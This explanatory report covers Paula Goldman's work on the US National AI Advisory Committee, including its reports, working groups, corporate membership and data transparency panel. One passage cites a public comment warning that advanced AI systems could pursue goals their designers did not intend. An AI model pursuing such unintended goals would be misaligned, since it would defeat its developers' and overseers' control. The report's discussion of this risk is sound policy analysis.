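# Paula Goldman's work on the US National AI Advisory Committee

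## The committee and Goldman's seat on it

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) is a panel of outside experts that advises the US President and the National AI Initiative Office (NAIIO), the White House office that coordinates federal work on AI. Congress called for it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The Commerce Department appointed the first 27 members in April 2022, and they first met that May. One of them was Paula Goldman, Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer at the business software company Salesforce, with a three-year term running to April 2025.

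The committee's legal basis is a single section of the U.S. Code, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*. Congress told the Secretary of Commerce to draw members from universities, companies, nonprofits and federal laboratories, and listed thirteen subjects for them to advise on. These include US competitiveness, the state of the science, workers who lose their jobs to AI, and the balance of funding across the federal AI program. Two of the subjects are close to Goldman's line of work: whether the government is adequately addressing ethical, legal and safety issues, and who is responsible when an AI system breaks existing law. Congress also wanted a first report within a year of 1 January 2021, but that deadline passed before the committee had any members.

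The U.S. Department of Commerce assigned the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its measurement and standards agency, to run the committee. Under the department's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024), in force late in Goldman's term, a NIST official calls or approves every meeting, approves the agenda and attends. The estimated cost to NIST is about $750,000 a year, plus the equivalent of two full-time staff.

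The Commerce Department called for nominations on 8 September 2021 and received 487 by the October deadline, according to NAIAC's (2023) Year One report, its first to the President. The selected nominees then went through a security and conflict-of-interest review, and each certified that they were not a registered lobbyist or foreign agent. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* listed the members and their employers on 14 April 2022. Commerce chose members in their individual capacity, so Goldman did not formally represent Salesforce.

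Goldman was the first person to hold Salesforce's ethics post, which covers how the company builds and deploys technology, including AI. Before that, Goldman was a vice president at Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and headed its Tech and Society Solutions Lab.

### From a draft to advice

Most of the work happened in working groups, each of which gathered evidence on one subject and drafted text for the rest of the committee to debate. In the first year there were five groups, and each member sat on two. Members heard from outsiders as well as relying on their own expertise. The October 2022 meeting at Stanford included an expert panel on each group's subject. The panel on trustworthy AI discussed what the government was doing right, and could do better, to promote fair and unbiased systems.

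A group's draft needed the full committee's agreement to become advice. It was labeled "non-decisional" and carried a disclaimer that its opinions were not the views of the full committee. The charter bars subgroups from sending work directly to NIST, the Secretary of Commerce, the NAIIO or the President.

*Implementing the NIST AI RMF With a Rights-Respecting Approach* (Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2023) shows the path from a working group's proposal to a committee recommendation. It concerns the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), NIST's voluntary guidance on identifying and managing AI risks. Members discussed the proposal at a meeting on 12 September 2023. NAIAC's archived *National AI Advisory Committee* page lists the title twice for October 2023, once as a non-decisional document and once as a recommendation, and only the recommendation is advice to the government.

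The committee cannot act without a quorum, which the charter sets at a simple majority of the members who have no conflict of interest in the matter, or half if the committee has an even number of members. According to NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Meeting Minutes* (2024) for 22 February, the chair moved a vote on each of four texts from the committee's law enforcement subcommittee, and every member present answered individually with "approve", "approve with edits" or "recuse". On the first text, 18 of the 19 voting members chose "approve with edits".

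Goldman attended that meeting online but is recorded as "not present" for all four votes. A committee document that lists all the members therefore does not establish that each of them voted for its text.

After a vote, the advice went to the President and the NAIIO. The periodic reports that Congress requires also go to many House and Senate committees through the Secretary of Commerce. The committee is purely advisory, so none of the recipients has to act on what it sends.

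It is harder to tell who wrote the text of the committee's reports. In July 2022 NIST announced a sole-source contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses to do research for the committee and draft its reports. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which followed the committee closely, published the list of tasks. In the Year One report, the committee credited the content to the five working groups and presented it as the consensus of all members, but noted that it did not necessarily match each member's complete opinion. So even where Goldman belonged to the group that worked on a passage, another member or a contractor could have written it.

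### The ethics rules

Members received travel expenses but no pay. They served as special government employees, a legal category for outsiders who work for the government temporarily, and so were subject to federal conflict-of-interest law. The charter required them to file a confidential financial disclosure form every year and to complete ethics training.

Recusal is the rule that most affects an executive at a technology company. A member may not take part in a federal matter, including the deliberation and the vote, if the member, a spouse, a minor child or an employer has a financial interest in it. The rule covers general policy as well as matters that concern one named company, unless an exception applies or officials grant a waiver. Without exceptions, it would probably have kept company employees out of much of the committee's work, because so much of it concerned how the government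 should treat AI products.

Members could speak publicly about AI as private individuals, but if they mentioned their membership, they had to add that the views were their own and did not represent the committee, NIST or the Commerce Department. Four members did this when they republished their section of the Year One report as *Member Perspective* (Haven, O’Sullivan and colleagues, 2023), which opened with a notice that they were writing as individual members. The rule also applied to Goldman, whose personal remarks on the committee's subjects are therefore not statements of its position.

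### Goldman's working groups

In the first year, Goldman sat on two of the committee's groups, Leadership in Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Leadership and Competitiveness. Victoria Espinel, head of the trade group BSA | The Software Alliance, chaired the first. Its eleven members looked at how to assess and govern the trustworthiness of AI systems. The committee uses "trustworthiness" to cover properties such as reliability, safety, security, accountability, explainability, privacy and fairness.

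Yll Bajraktari, former executive director of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an earlier federal advisory body, chaired the second group. Its name is a little misleading, because its nine members dealt mainly with how the government organizes itself: the operations of the NAIIO, the coordination of federal AI activities, and laws or regulations that keep the government from providing strategic leadership on AI. Espinel and the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho sat on both of Goldman's groups. The committee's chair, Miriam Vogel, and vice chair, James Manyika, belonged to every group by virtue of their offices.

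The committee reorganized in mid-2023. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report*, dated 22 June 2023, listed nine new focus areas, including "Generative and NextGen AI: Safety and Assurance". (Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content.) Goldman's biographies, such as Salesforce's *Paula Goldman, EVP, Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer*, mention chairing a generative AI working group but give no dates. In *FAQs on Foundation Models and Generative AI*, a committee document reflecting their understanding as of 28 August 2023, Clark, Danks and colleagues (2023) named Goldman as the group's chair and David Danks, a professor of data science and philosophy at the University of California, San Diego, as vice chair.

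Goldman seems to have chaired the generative AI group for a fairly short time. The committee had five working groups when they reported to it on 22 February 2024, and the generative AI group was not among them. If the group started work around the time of the June announcement, she chaired it for at most about eight months. The exact start and end dates are unclear.

By that February meeting Goldman was a member of the Safety, Trust, and Rights group but did not lead it. At the meeting Goldman acted as chair for one item, inviting members' questions after an expert panel on data transparency. An agenda NAIAC (2024) issued for 5 March lists Janet Haven, executive director of the research institute Data & Society, as co-chair. The archived committee page, which dates from autumn 2024 or later, calls the group "Rights, Trust and Safety" and lists Haven, Ho and IBM's Christina Montgomery as chairs,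 with Goldman still a member.

Goldman is not on the workforce group's first-year roster or the later one. The first-year roster had nine names under Trooper Sanders of the nonprofit Benefits Data Trust. The later one has four, with Sanders and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the federation of labor unions, as chairs. Neither roster links Goldman to drafting the committee's advice on jobs and training, though she could debate and vote on it like every other member.

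### Company employees on the committee

Twelve of the 27 original members (44%) worked for companies that build or sell AI: Google, Workday, Anthropic, Salesforce, Microsoft, DataRobot, IBM, Parity, Credo AI, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA and SAS. Seven members came from universities, six from nonprofits and one from organized labor. The remaining member was Espinel, whose trade group represents software companies. None of the 27 listed a federal laboratory as an employer, although Congress had named laboratories as one source of members.

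The count depends somewhat on who is included. Credo AI sells software for governing AI systems and Parity was a start-up concerned with algorithmic risk, so their interests differ from those of a company selling chatbots or chips. Excluding those two lowers the count from twelve to ten. Adding Espinel to the twelve raises it to thirteen, which was exactly half the committee after Zoë Baird of the Markle Foundation resigned in October 2022 to join the Commerce Department.

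The plainest published objection to company executives serving on a federal AI advisory body concerns a different body, the NSCAI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objected that executives from Google, Oracle and Amazon sat on it while their companies stood to profit from its recommendations. The argument applies to NAIAC to the extent that a recommendation affects what the government buys or regulates. It is weaker for advice on subjects such as federal labor statistics.

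CAIDP criticized NAIAC itself for a lack of openness. In a letter of 28 October 2022, it accused the committee of failing to comply with the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the law on how such bodies must operate in public. It asked the committee to post its documents, give the public a meaningful part in its work and justify using a contractor to write the report. The public comments on the October meeting appeared on the committee's website after the letter. This doesn't settle the question about company seats, since a well-balanced committee can still be secretive, but closed working papers make it harder for outsiders to check who influenced what.

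The sharpest criticism of corporate influence came from four of the committee's own members. In a joint statement in the Year One report, Haven, Ballantyne, Liz O'Sullivan of the start-up Vera (previously of Parity) and the law professor Frank Pasquale called for a US strategy that "prioritizes civil and human rights over corporate concerns", and pointed to the money, data, computing power and talent that AI companies had amassed. Their argument was about the substance of the committee's advice. They did not ask for fewer company members, but they did ask that the public be able to see where members disagreed.

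In the committee's defense, company employees were a minority of the original appointees, and the academics, nonprofit leaders and union official who served with them could vote against them. The committee also had recusal rules for direct conflicts of interest.

The votes of February 2024 give both replies limited support. One recommendation would have narrowed an exception that let federal agencies leave common commercial products out of their public inventories of AI uses. Ashley Llorens of Microsoft recused himself. Members from Google, IBM and Amazon Web Services voted in favor, some of them subject to edits, and the minutes contain no explanation of why he recused himself and they did not. Attendance also gave employees of AI companies a narrow majority in the first vote that day. They made up ten of the 19 members voting, on the count used above, although they were a minority of the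 full committee. Nobody voted against any of the four texts, so this majority did not decide any of the outcomes.

The balance was most uneven at the drafting stage, in the generative AI group that Goldman chaired. Five of its six members worked for companies that build or sell AI: Goldman, Llorens, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Haniyeh Mahmoudian of DataRobot and Swami Sivasubramanian of Amazon Web Services. Danks was the only academic. This arrangement was reasonably defensible, since companies held much of the practical knowledge about generative AI in 2023 and the full committee still had to approve any recommendation. But the people who wrote the first draft decided what the rest of the committee would debate. The parallel group on rights-respecting AI had the opposite makeup, and its only members were the four people who wrote the joint statement. In the later list, Goldman and Llorens are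 in a group with two of those four, Haven and O'Sullivan.

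## The Year One report of 2023

The committee's first report to the President is dated May 2023, but the official announcement came on 22 June, according to Nextgov's *First AI advisory committee report stresses getting regulatory balance right* (2023). The report set out 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions under four themes: trustworthy AI, research and development, the US workforce, and international cooperation. The committee presented them as its consensus and attributed none to Goldman or any other individual member.

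The committee had five working groups but only four themes. U.S. Leadership and Competitiveness, one of Goldman's two groups, had no theme of its own. The report covers its subject, how the government organizes its work on AI, under trustworthy AI, the theme that shares its name with Goldman's other group. That theme has ten of the 24 actions, more than any other, so Goldman's groups probably did the groundwork for a large part of the report. However, the committee did not record which group drafted which action, so the links below are mostly inferred from each group's remit.

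### The AI Risk Management Framework

For its first recommended action under trustworthy AI, NAIAC asked the White House to encourage federal agencies to adopt NIST's AI RMF, or similar policies, for every phase of an AI system's life. As a start, it proposed that the President issue an executive order directing at least three agencies to pilot the framework. Within a year, the agencies would report what they had learned, including the difficulties, the benefits and whether wider use made sense. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies are run, would then arrange a review of the results, or the NAIIO or another suitable body would do so.

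The committee favored the framework partly because it already existed. NIST had published it in January 2023 after long consultation, and it was general enough for any country, industry or use of AI. It also covered both social and technical risks, so an agency could use it to look for discrimination as well as software errors. The pilot would test how well the framework worked inside the government before anyone extended it.

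But the framework was voluntary. Nextgov's *President's AI advisory committee says the government needs clearer leadership* (2023), a news report on the draft, noted that neither the AI RMF nor the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was enforceable. The proposed order would have bound as few as three agencies and only encouraged the others.

NAIAC suggested using training, the exchange of good practice, procurement policies, and conditions on federal funding to press private companies to adopt the AI RMF. OMB, for example, could guide agencies to make sure that their contractors had adopted it or a similar framework. Training would leave the decision to the company, but a purchasing condition would have made the voluntary framework close to compulsory for federal suppliers. The committee did not settle what would count as a similar framework or who would check.

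These proposals fit the remit of the trustworthy AI group. In her personal statement in the report, Victoria Espinel introduces herself as the group's chair and then writes mainly about the framework, the pilot and private adoption, which is the closest the report comes to crediting the group.

### Leadership in the White House and the agencies

For most of its existence, the NAIIO had done its coordinating work with only three full-time employees on loan from other agencies, with nine advisers in total. It had lacked a director since August 2022, and the post of US Chief Technology Officer had been empty throughout the Biden administration. NAIAC asked the President to fill both posts immediately. It also recommended that the NAIIO have at least six permanent, full-time staff who knew both AI governance and how to coordinate the executive branch.

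The committee, which NIST administered, also wanted more money for NIST's work on AI. Congress had authorized over $1 billion for several agencies in fiscal year 2021 under the National AI Initiative Act, but had not appropriated all of it. The committee argued that NIST needed a steady budget to build facilities for testing AI systems and to teach people how to use the AI RMF.

The National Security Council, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, two other White House councils, and the departments of State, Commerce and Labor each handled technology policy from their own perspective. NAIAC believed this overlap produced redundant work and confused businesses and civil society groups, so it proposed two new institutions to address it.

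The report proposed a Chief Responsible AI Officer, a permanent post in OMB or the NAIIO. The officer would apply the principles of trustworthy AI across agencies, draw up a common strategy, and decide which agencies needed their own chief AI officer. The report also proposed an Emerging Technology Council at a much higher level, possibly chaired by the Vice President. Its suggested members included the National Security Advisor, the US Trade Representative and ten cabinet secretaries. The council would cover AI and other new technologies, and would give equal weight to civil rights and equity, the economy, and national security.

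The committee described its proposals as "alternate ways" to organize AI leadership, any one of which could be enough. This was reasonable, since outsiders could not easily judge which arrangement would work inside a particular White House. It also weakened the advice, because an administration could choose the least demanding option and still claim to have followed it.

The evidence was stronger for the proposal on individual agencies. A 2019 executive order had required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for AI. By NAIAC's count, 36 of 40 major agencies had not published one. A later order required agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, but 13 of 23 large agencies known to have significant uses in 2020 had not done so.

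The committee traced part of this failure to a lack of senior people in charge. Agencies had to name an official to coordinate the work but could give the job to junior staff. The committee therefore recommended another executive order requiring agencies to appoint a senior official with enough authority and staff. The official would decide whether an AI tool was appropriate, then oversee its use and check that purchases met the agency's principles. At a minimum, the order would cover the cabinet departments and the other large agencies subject to the Chief Financial Officers Act.

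All of this matches the remit of the U.S. Leadership and Competitiveness group, though this is again an inference. The footnotes cite work connected to two of Goldman's colleagues in the group. The figures on agencies' compliance came from a study by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and group member Daniel Ho. The committee cited the NSCAI's final report and a report by the Special Competitive Studies Project among the precedents for a White House coordinating body. Yll Bajraktari, the group's chair, had led the NSCAI and was chief executive of the Special Competitive Studies Project. Goldman's name does not appear in the footnotes.

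### Smaller organizations and civil rights enforcement

Small and medium-sized organizations rarely have the money or staff for a division devoted to trustworthy AI. Regulators were proposing to require audits without clear guidance on how to comply. NAIAC recommended a task force drawn from the Small Business Administration, NIST, the National Science Foundation and the General Services Administration. The task force would set up a public-private body to develop and test practical methods, train people and sometimes advise organizations directly. Anyone could use the body's materials for free.

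Industry would help fund this body, along with the government and philanthropists, which raises a question about its independence. Under the committee's safeguards, commercial considerations were not to guide the work, the body would disclose its funding every year, and most of its projects would have to address needs identified through public outreach, particularly to affected communities. Funders would still have seats on its advisory boards.

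The proposal on civil rights was closer to ordinary law enforcement. Anti-discrimination law already applies when a company uses AI to make a decision, for example when hiring software screens out people with disabilities. But discrimination is hard to prove, because a rejected applicant seldom knows what data the software used or how it affected different groups, and civil rights agencies often cannot see this either. Yet prosecutors often have to show a court that someone plausibly suffered discrimination because of a protected characteristic or a specific policy.

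NAIAC recommended at least $4.45 million more for the Justice Department. The department's program on civil rights and AI listed one attorney and had requested 24 full-time employees. Nextgov reported that Congress had funded 16 attorney positions for fiscal year 2023, so the staffing gap may already have been narrowing. The committee also suggested fellowships and temporary assignments to bring in technologists.

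The committee was more cautious about civil investigative demands, which let an agency compel a company to hand over evidence. The Justice Department already had this power in antitrust cases and cases of fraud against the government. For algorithmic discrimination, the committee asked the government only to determine whether such powers would help.

Both proposals probably came from the trustworthy AI group, whose remit included accountability and legal rights. Committee members from companies that build AI joined the consensus for more civil rights enforcement money, even though their employers could become targets of these investigations. In the dispute over company seats, this is some evidence against the idea that company members kept the committee away from enforcement. The hesitation over compulsory powers fits that idea better, but the report does not show who hesitated.

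### The workforce and the other themes

Goldman was not in the groups that worked on the other three themes. On research and development, NAIAC called for studies of AI in its social setting, an observatory to measure progress in the field, and a national pool of computing power and data for researchers. Its international proposals included translating the AI RMF and promoting it abroad, and spending at least $60 million over five years on a research institute shared with allies.

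The workforce theme came from Trooper Sanders's group, so Goldman's only documented part in it was as a member of the full committee. The first of its six actions concerned data. The Labor Department's job market data relies heavily on surveys and is often useful nationally, but it typically lacks the current, local detail that workers and employers need. The committee cited an estimate that at least a third of the activities in about 60 percent of jobs could be automated by 2030. If jobs change that fast, a worker choosing a training course needs to know which skills local employers want now.

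NAIAC therefore asked the department to prioritize and seek funding for real-time data that would support conclusions about states, regions and localities. The data would have privacy rules as strict as those of the Census Bureau, which may use the data it collects only for statistics. The committee also wanted the department to study gig workers more closely, including how their work affects their health.

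The other five actions were about the government's own supply of talent. Federal salaries could not match private ones, hiring was slow, and one agency had reported more than 2,000 open positions requiring digital skills. The most ambitious remedy was a United States Digital Service Academy, a degree-granting university modeled on the military academies, with a first class of 500. Graduates would work for the government for five years in return for their education. The idea came from the NSCAI, and the committee added courses in public administration and the social side of technology. Existing colleges could offer similar degrees on similar terms.

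The committee recommended giving current government employees new AI career tracks, incentives for training, and introductory material modeled on Finland's *Elements of AI* course. It also wanted to strengthen programs that bring technologists into government for short terms, such as the U.S. Digital Service and the Presidential Innovation Fellows, and raised the option of a civilian reserve whose members would work for agencies up to 38 days a year.

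The immigration proposal was the least developed. More than half of the US AI workforce was born abroad, as were about 66 percent of the country's AI graduates. The committee described the obstacles they faced, such as long waits for permanent residency and the lottery for H-1B work visas, which were capped at 65,000 a year plus 20,000 for people with graduate degrees. It recommended lowering barriers but did not propose a new cap, a new visa or a change to the country quotas.

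Under the theme "Supporting the U.S. Workforce," only the data proposal dealt directly with workers whom AI could displace. That autumn, the committee made three recommendations on particular groups of workers and on public education. NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), a list of the committee's documents, dates the first, *Second Chance Skills and Opportunity Moonshot*, to October 2023 and the other two to November.

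NAIAC's *National Campaign on Lifelong AI Career Success* (2023) asked the administration to help older workers into AI careers, especially veterans, military spouses and caregivers. The campaign would counter the belief that older people cannot learn high-tech jobs and seek measurable commitments from employers on hiring, mentoring and training. The paper gave no budget and argued mostly from general job-market conditions, such as the overrepresentation of older workers among the long-term unemployed.

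NAIAC's *Enhancing AI Literacy for the United States of America* (2023) was broader and more detailed. It called for a national campaign to teach people what AI is, where they encounter it, and what its benefits and risks are. The priority groups included adults in jobs that AI was likely to displace. The paper proposed that companies voluntarily fund teaching that did not promote their products, and that a literacy fund draw on voluntary contributions or revenue that Congress raised. It also suggested that labor unions demand AI training in contract negotiations.

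Public unease was one reason for the campaign. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI had risen from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. This is a debatable argument for literacy, since people who learn more about AI may become more concerned. In its February 2024 minutes, NAIAC (2024) credited the campaign to its education and awareness group, not to either group Goldman sat on in the first year.

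### The statement on rights

Janet Haven, Liz O'Sullivan, Amanda Ballantyne and Frank Pasquale joined the consensus on the Year One report but said in a statement that its foundation was wrong. Goldman and 21 other members did not sign the statement, so her missing signature is only weak evidence that she disagreed with it. All four signatories had taken part in the work they criticized, Haven and O'Sullivan in the trustworthy AI group with Goldman, and Ballantyne and Pasquale in the workforce group.

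Haven and colleagues welcomed many of the recommendations as useful for immediate needs, but objected that the committee had collected tactical measures without first committing to a set of values. They had pressed it to base its work on a framework of rights like the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022. The committee did cite the Blueprint, for example as a guide for the proposed Chief Responsible AI Officer, but the four called this "insufficient".

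They wanted Congress to pass laws, starting with comprehensive data privacy protections, followed by public-interest audits with public participation and assessments of AI systems' effects, with ways to reduce harm and compensate for it. They also listed subjects the committee had neglected, including low-wage workers "hired, fired, surveilled, and managed by algorithmic systems", whom the workforce theme barely covered, and the use of AI in criminal justice. The chair and vice chair acknowledged the criminal justice omission in their opening letter and pointed to a separate subcommittee on law enforcement, which NIST described as established by June 2023, with its membership settled in April.

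The disagreement with the rest of the report was largely about who decides what is acceptable. Under risk management, an organization examines its own system in a particular setting, weighs the benefits against the possible harms, and reduces the harms it finds. If a landlord uses software to screen tenants, for example, the AI RMF would help the landlord look for and correct bias, but the landlord would decide how much remaining bias to tolerate. A rights-based approach starts with what the applicant is owed, such as equal treatment and a way to contest the decision, and a landlord who doesn't provide these has violated the applicant's rights, however useful the software is.

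The committee's choice can be defended on practical grounds. The President, the report's main reader, could order a pilot of the AI RMF without waiting for Congress. Risk management also adapts to new uses of AI more easily than a statute does. Like the AI RMF, the Blueprint would not have given anyone enforceable rights, which is why the four also asked for legislation.

Their objection is still strong, because a voluntary process offers little to the people it fails. NAIAC seemed to accept part of this argument. In the introduction, the members affirmed that people deserve to know when a decision is automated and should always have recourse, such as a human who can intervene. But of the ten actions under trustworthy AI, only the one on civil rights enforcement was mainly about giving existing rights more force. The committee moved closer to the four members' position in October 2023, when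 it adopted a recommendation on applying the AI RMF in a way that respects rights.

Goldman was one of six members who contributed individual statements to the report, and hers was about generative AI. She wrote that governments and businesses needed to "come together and create guardrails", and listed privacy, accuracy, intellectual property and effects on the workplace as problems that required both policy and technical solutions. Democratic decisions usually take longer than technical development, and Goldman wanted to narrow the gap. She hoped the committee would publish what it learned as it went along. Her statement did not mention the AI RMF, the proposed offices or the dispute over rights.

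## Generative AI and data transparency, 2023 to 2024

According to NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024), the committee met almost every month in its second year and published short papers on single subjects. One was an August 2023 FAQ on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt into chatbots and other products. The FAQ names the members of Goldman's generative AI group, which almost certainly wrote it. NIST classifies the FAQ as non-decisional.

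The group probably also drafted NAIAC's October 2023 recommendation, *Generative AI Away from the Frontier*, since the subject fits the group's remit. The text lists no drafters, however, and it could have come from the committee's group on AI futures, whose focus NIST gave as "Sustaining Innovation in Next Gen AI".

The October recommendation cites a briefing on the transparency of open-source models that Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist, gave the committee on 3 August 2023. It is unclear whether Goldman's group organized the briefing. Francesca Rossi of IBM and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio sent written comments for the same meeting, according to NIST's *NAIAC Public Comments*. Two trade associations for copyright owners had written to the committee in February 2023, but the recommendation does not address copyright.

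### Generative AI behind the frontier

In July 2023 several technology companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. These covered only generative models more powerful overall than the industry's most advanced systems at the time, so a literal reading excluded every system already on the market.

NAIAC was concerned about this gap. Off-frontier systems are less capable than the best ones, but many more people can use them, often without supervision. The committee admitted that it could not draw a clear line between them and frontier systems, partly because developers have different aims, such as training on as much data as possible or building the smallest model that works.

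AI systems less advanced than the best ones can still do damage. Someone could use one of these off-frontier systems to learn how to make a chemical weapon or a new computer virus, or to find a person's private address or a company's trade secrets. The system could also produce harmful content very quickly, either because a user asks for disinformation or because it generates false information by mistake. NAIAC stressed that nobody outside a few companies knew how large these risks were.

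The committee's advice depended on who controls access to a model. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can test it and may already understand the risks, but such companies have usually kept the results to themselves. NAIAC therefore asked the administration to encourage companies to extend their voluntary commitments to these models, according to the risk each one poses. The companies would allow independent testing, identify risks and share what they learned.

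Open-source systems such as Llama 2 present a different problem because anyone can modify them and remove the original safeguards. Testing the original release therefore reveals little about the altered copies. Private companies have the most experience of attacking generative AI systems to find their weaknesses, but legal and technical barriers can keep them from working with open-source ones. Universities, civil society groups and government bodies can use open-source systems more easily but often lack the experience. NAIAC wanted NIST to bring all these groups together to build test environments, measurements and tools that would work on many variants of a model.

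The committee did not propose restricting open-source AI. It pointed out that open systems help individuals and small companies that cannot afford to build their own, and that open-source software has historically been easier to understand than proprietary software. Citing Liang's briefing, it added that generative AI may be an exception.

Larsen, executive director of the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, made the main argument against voluntary standards in a comment to the committee dated 18 October 2023 (Larsen, 2023). Larsen argued that some companies would not adopt the standards, and that the standards might be too weak, because companies have a financial incentive to keep scaling up their systems even when the risks are severe. Larsen was writing about frontier models and wanted the government to license them, but the point about incentives also applies to older products, since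 a company gains little from publicizing a fault in something it already sells.

In the committee's favor, it wanted the assessments partly to find out where regulation was needed. A binding rule written in October 2023 would have been based on guesswork. But voluntary reporting is a poor way to collect this evidence, because the companies with the worst results have the most reason to withhold them. NAIAC's *AI Safety* (2024) later provided some evidence of this problem, citing reporting by the journalist Julia Angwin that found little sign of companies evaluating their models for societal safety. It also noted a contrary statement from Angela Jiang of OpenAI.

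The proposal for open-source systems is stronger, since NIST and its partners could download a model and test it without the developer's cooperation. If Goldman's group did write the draft, it also matters that most of the group's members worked for AI companies and that the draft included no binding requirements for such companies. Its proposals did go further than what the companies had promised in July.

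### The statement on existential risk

Also in October 2023, the committee issued a two-sentence statement, *On AI and Existential Risk*. Existential risk is the risk that AI could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The committee said that arguments about it "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI" or crowd out AI's potential benefits.

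Someone very worried about extinction could agree with both sentences, since they neither deny the risk nor estimate its size. But the committee warned only that concern about catastrophe could crowd out attention to present harms. It gave no evidence that this was happening, and it did not add that attention to present harms could crowd out preparation for a catastrophe. Its other papers that month were broader or more neutral. NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023) described dangers ranging from biased algorithms to threats to global security. The recommendation on off-frontier systems took no position on whether an AI system might itself threaten humanity.

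The statement is non-decisional and names no members, so it is not evidence of Goldman's own view.

Larsen's comment argued for the opposite priority, though Larsen did not mention the statement. It was the only written comment that NIST listed for the committee's meeting on 19 October. Larsen saw a significant chance that AI would seriously threaten national security within three to ten years. The computing power used to train advanced systems had been growing about 4.2-fold a year, and AI was already automating parts of AI research, which could speed up progress further. Larsen feared that AI systems would pursue goals their designers did not intend and that people would use AI to build weapons. Besides licensing, Larsen proposed a registry of advanced AI chips, an emergency power to pause dangerous projects, and an international agreement not to build smarter-than-human AI until adequate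 safety techniques exist.

These positions are compatible in principle, since a government can both enforce civil rights law and keep a registry of chips, but they compete for staff, money and political attention. The committee did not explain why existing risks should come first, even though its remit from Congress included progress toward artificial general intelligence.

### The data transparency panel

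Goldman's later group, Safety, Trust, and Rights, organized a panel on 22 February 2024 about the data used to build AI models. The group asked four experts what minimum standards of data transparency model creators should meet. Goldman opened the questions, but NAIAC's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) record no opinion from her on the subject.

Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, argued that a model's training data largely determines its strengths and risks. Methods for testing finished models were still immature, so outsiders also needed to know about the data. Jernite proposed a short list of facts every developer should disclose.

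Jon Iwata of the Data & Trust Alliance, a business consortium, presented eight standards that its members had already developed. They cover a dataset's source, legal rights, privacy protections, date, type, method of generation, intended use and lineage, meaning its history as it passes from one dataset to another. Part of Iwata's argument was that companies spend a lot of time preparing data and that a common format would save some of it.

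The other two speakers came from health care, where people have argued about sensitive data for much longer. Jeffery Smith of the Department of Health and Human Services described a federal rule that gives clinicians basic information about the algorithms in their software, so they can judge whether the algorithms are fair, valid and safe. Companies had feared for their trade secrets, but Smith said the department had not asked them to "give away the store". Meghan Dierks of Komodo Health wanted developers to be able to tell whether a dataset is complete and suitable for its intended use, and warned that the details that make health data useful can allow someone to identify patients.

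Members asked how standards could work across countries and how to help practitioners follow them. They also asked how much access testers need to the training data when a test exposes a weakness. Some objected to exploitative data collection outside health care and wanted to know how individuals could get more value from their own data. The minutes don't attribute these questions to particular members or report the answers.

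In May 2024, the committee published *Towards Standards for Data Transparency for AI Models*, which lists Goldman as one of six contributors. A quorum approved the text. Its four findings were that training data matters for regulating AI, that there is no shared definition of data transparency, that disclosure conflicts with privacy and trade secrets but the conflicts are manageable, and that standards need continuing input from many groups, including marginalized communities. The paper mentions uncertainty about copyright only in a footnote.

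These findings are sensible but leave the group's question to the panel unanswered. The committee did not choose a minimum list, say whether disclosure should be compulsory, or name an agency to take charge. The document was a record of proceedings, so it reported what the experts said and made no recommendations to the government.

### What a minimum standard would contain

Jernite gave the most specific answer. Hugging Face's *AI Data Transparency Remarks for NAIAC Panel* proposes that developers, at a minimum, list every dataset used to develop a system, with its size and purpose. They would also list each dataset's sources and the conditions under which they obtained the data.

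Suppose a retailer trains a customer support chatbot on 400,000 conversations. Its own chat service supplied 300,000, a call-center company licensed 80,000 to it, and paid contractors wrote the remaining 20,000. The table compares how Jernite's minimum and the default profile in NIST's July 2026 draft standard would apply to this invented dataset.

| Item | Entry for the example | Jernite's minimum | NIST's default profile |
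|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Training a support chatbot | Required | Recommended if the dataset has a defined task |
| Size | 400,000 conversations | Required | Optional |
| Sources | Own chat service, call-center company, contractors | Required | Recommended |
| How the developer obtained the data | Terms of service, license, paid work | Required | Optional |
| Personal information | Customers' names and order details | Not a separate item | Required if known |

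Using Jernite's items, a journalist could check the retailer's terms of service to see whether customers had agreed to this use of their conversations. A regulator could ask the same about the call-center company. The retailer would also have to list its other datasets, including the web text used to train the underlying model, which could be difficult if it had bought the model from a company that kept its data secret.

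*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), the NIST draft, is stricter than Jernite about personal information but more lenient about almost everything else. The retailer could conform to the default profile without giving the dataset's size or sources, as long as it said something about its composition and described the personal information. In the basic template for models, the entire training field is optional. The standard is also voluntary, so "required" only means that a developer must fill in the field before claiming to conform.

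The draft allows this flexibility partly because it is meant for organizations of any size and for every type of AI model. Amironesei and Dunietz also point to the same conflicts with privacy and confidential information that the panel discussed, and to the difficulty of understanding longer documents and keeping them up to date. NIST took comments until 16 September 2026 and plans to submit a final version to the US committee that works on international AI standards.

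*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that even compulsory disclosure often misses its goals. Daniel Ho, one of the co-authors, contributed to the May 2024 proceedings alongside Goldman.

Part of their criticism is that laws require disclosure of the wrong information. A customer of the retailer may want to know whether the chatbot was trained on her conversations, but she cannot learn this from a general description of the dataset. She would need a way to query the data, which no current policy requires. An auditor checking whether the conversations were representative of the retailer's customers would need a large random sample or the full dataset.

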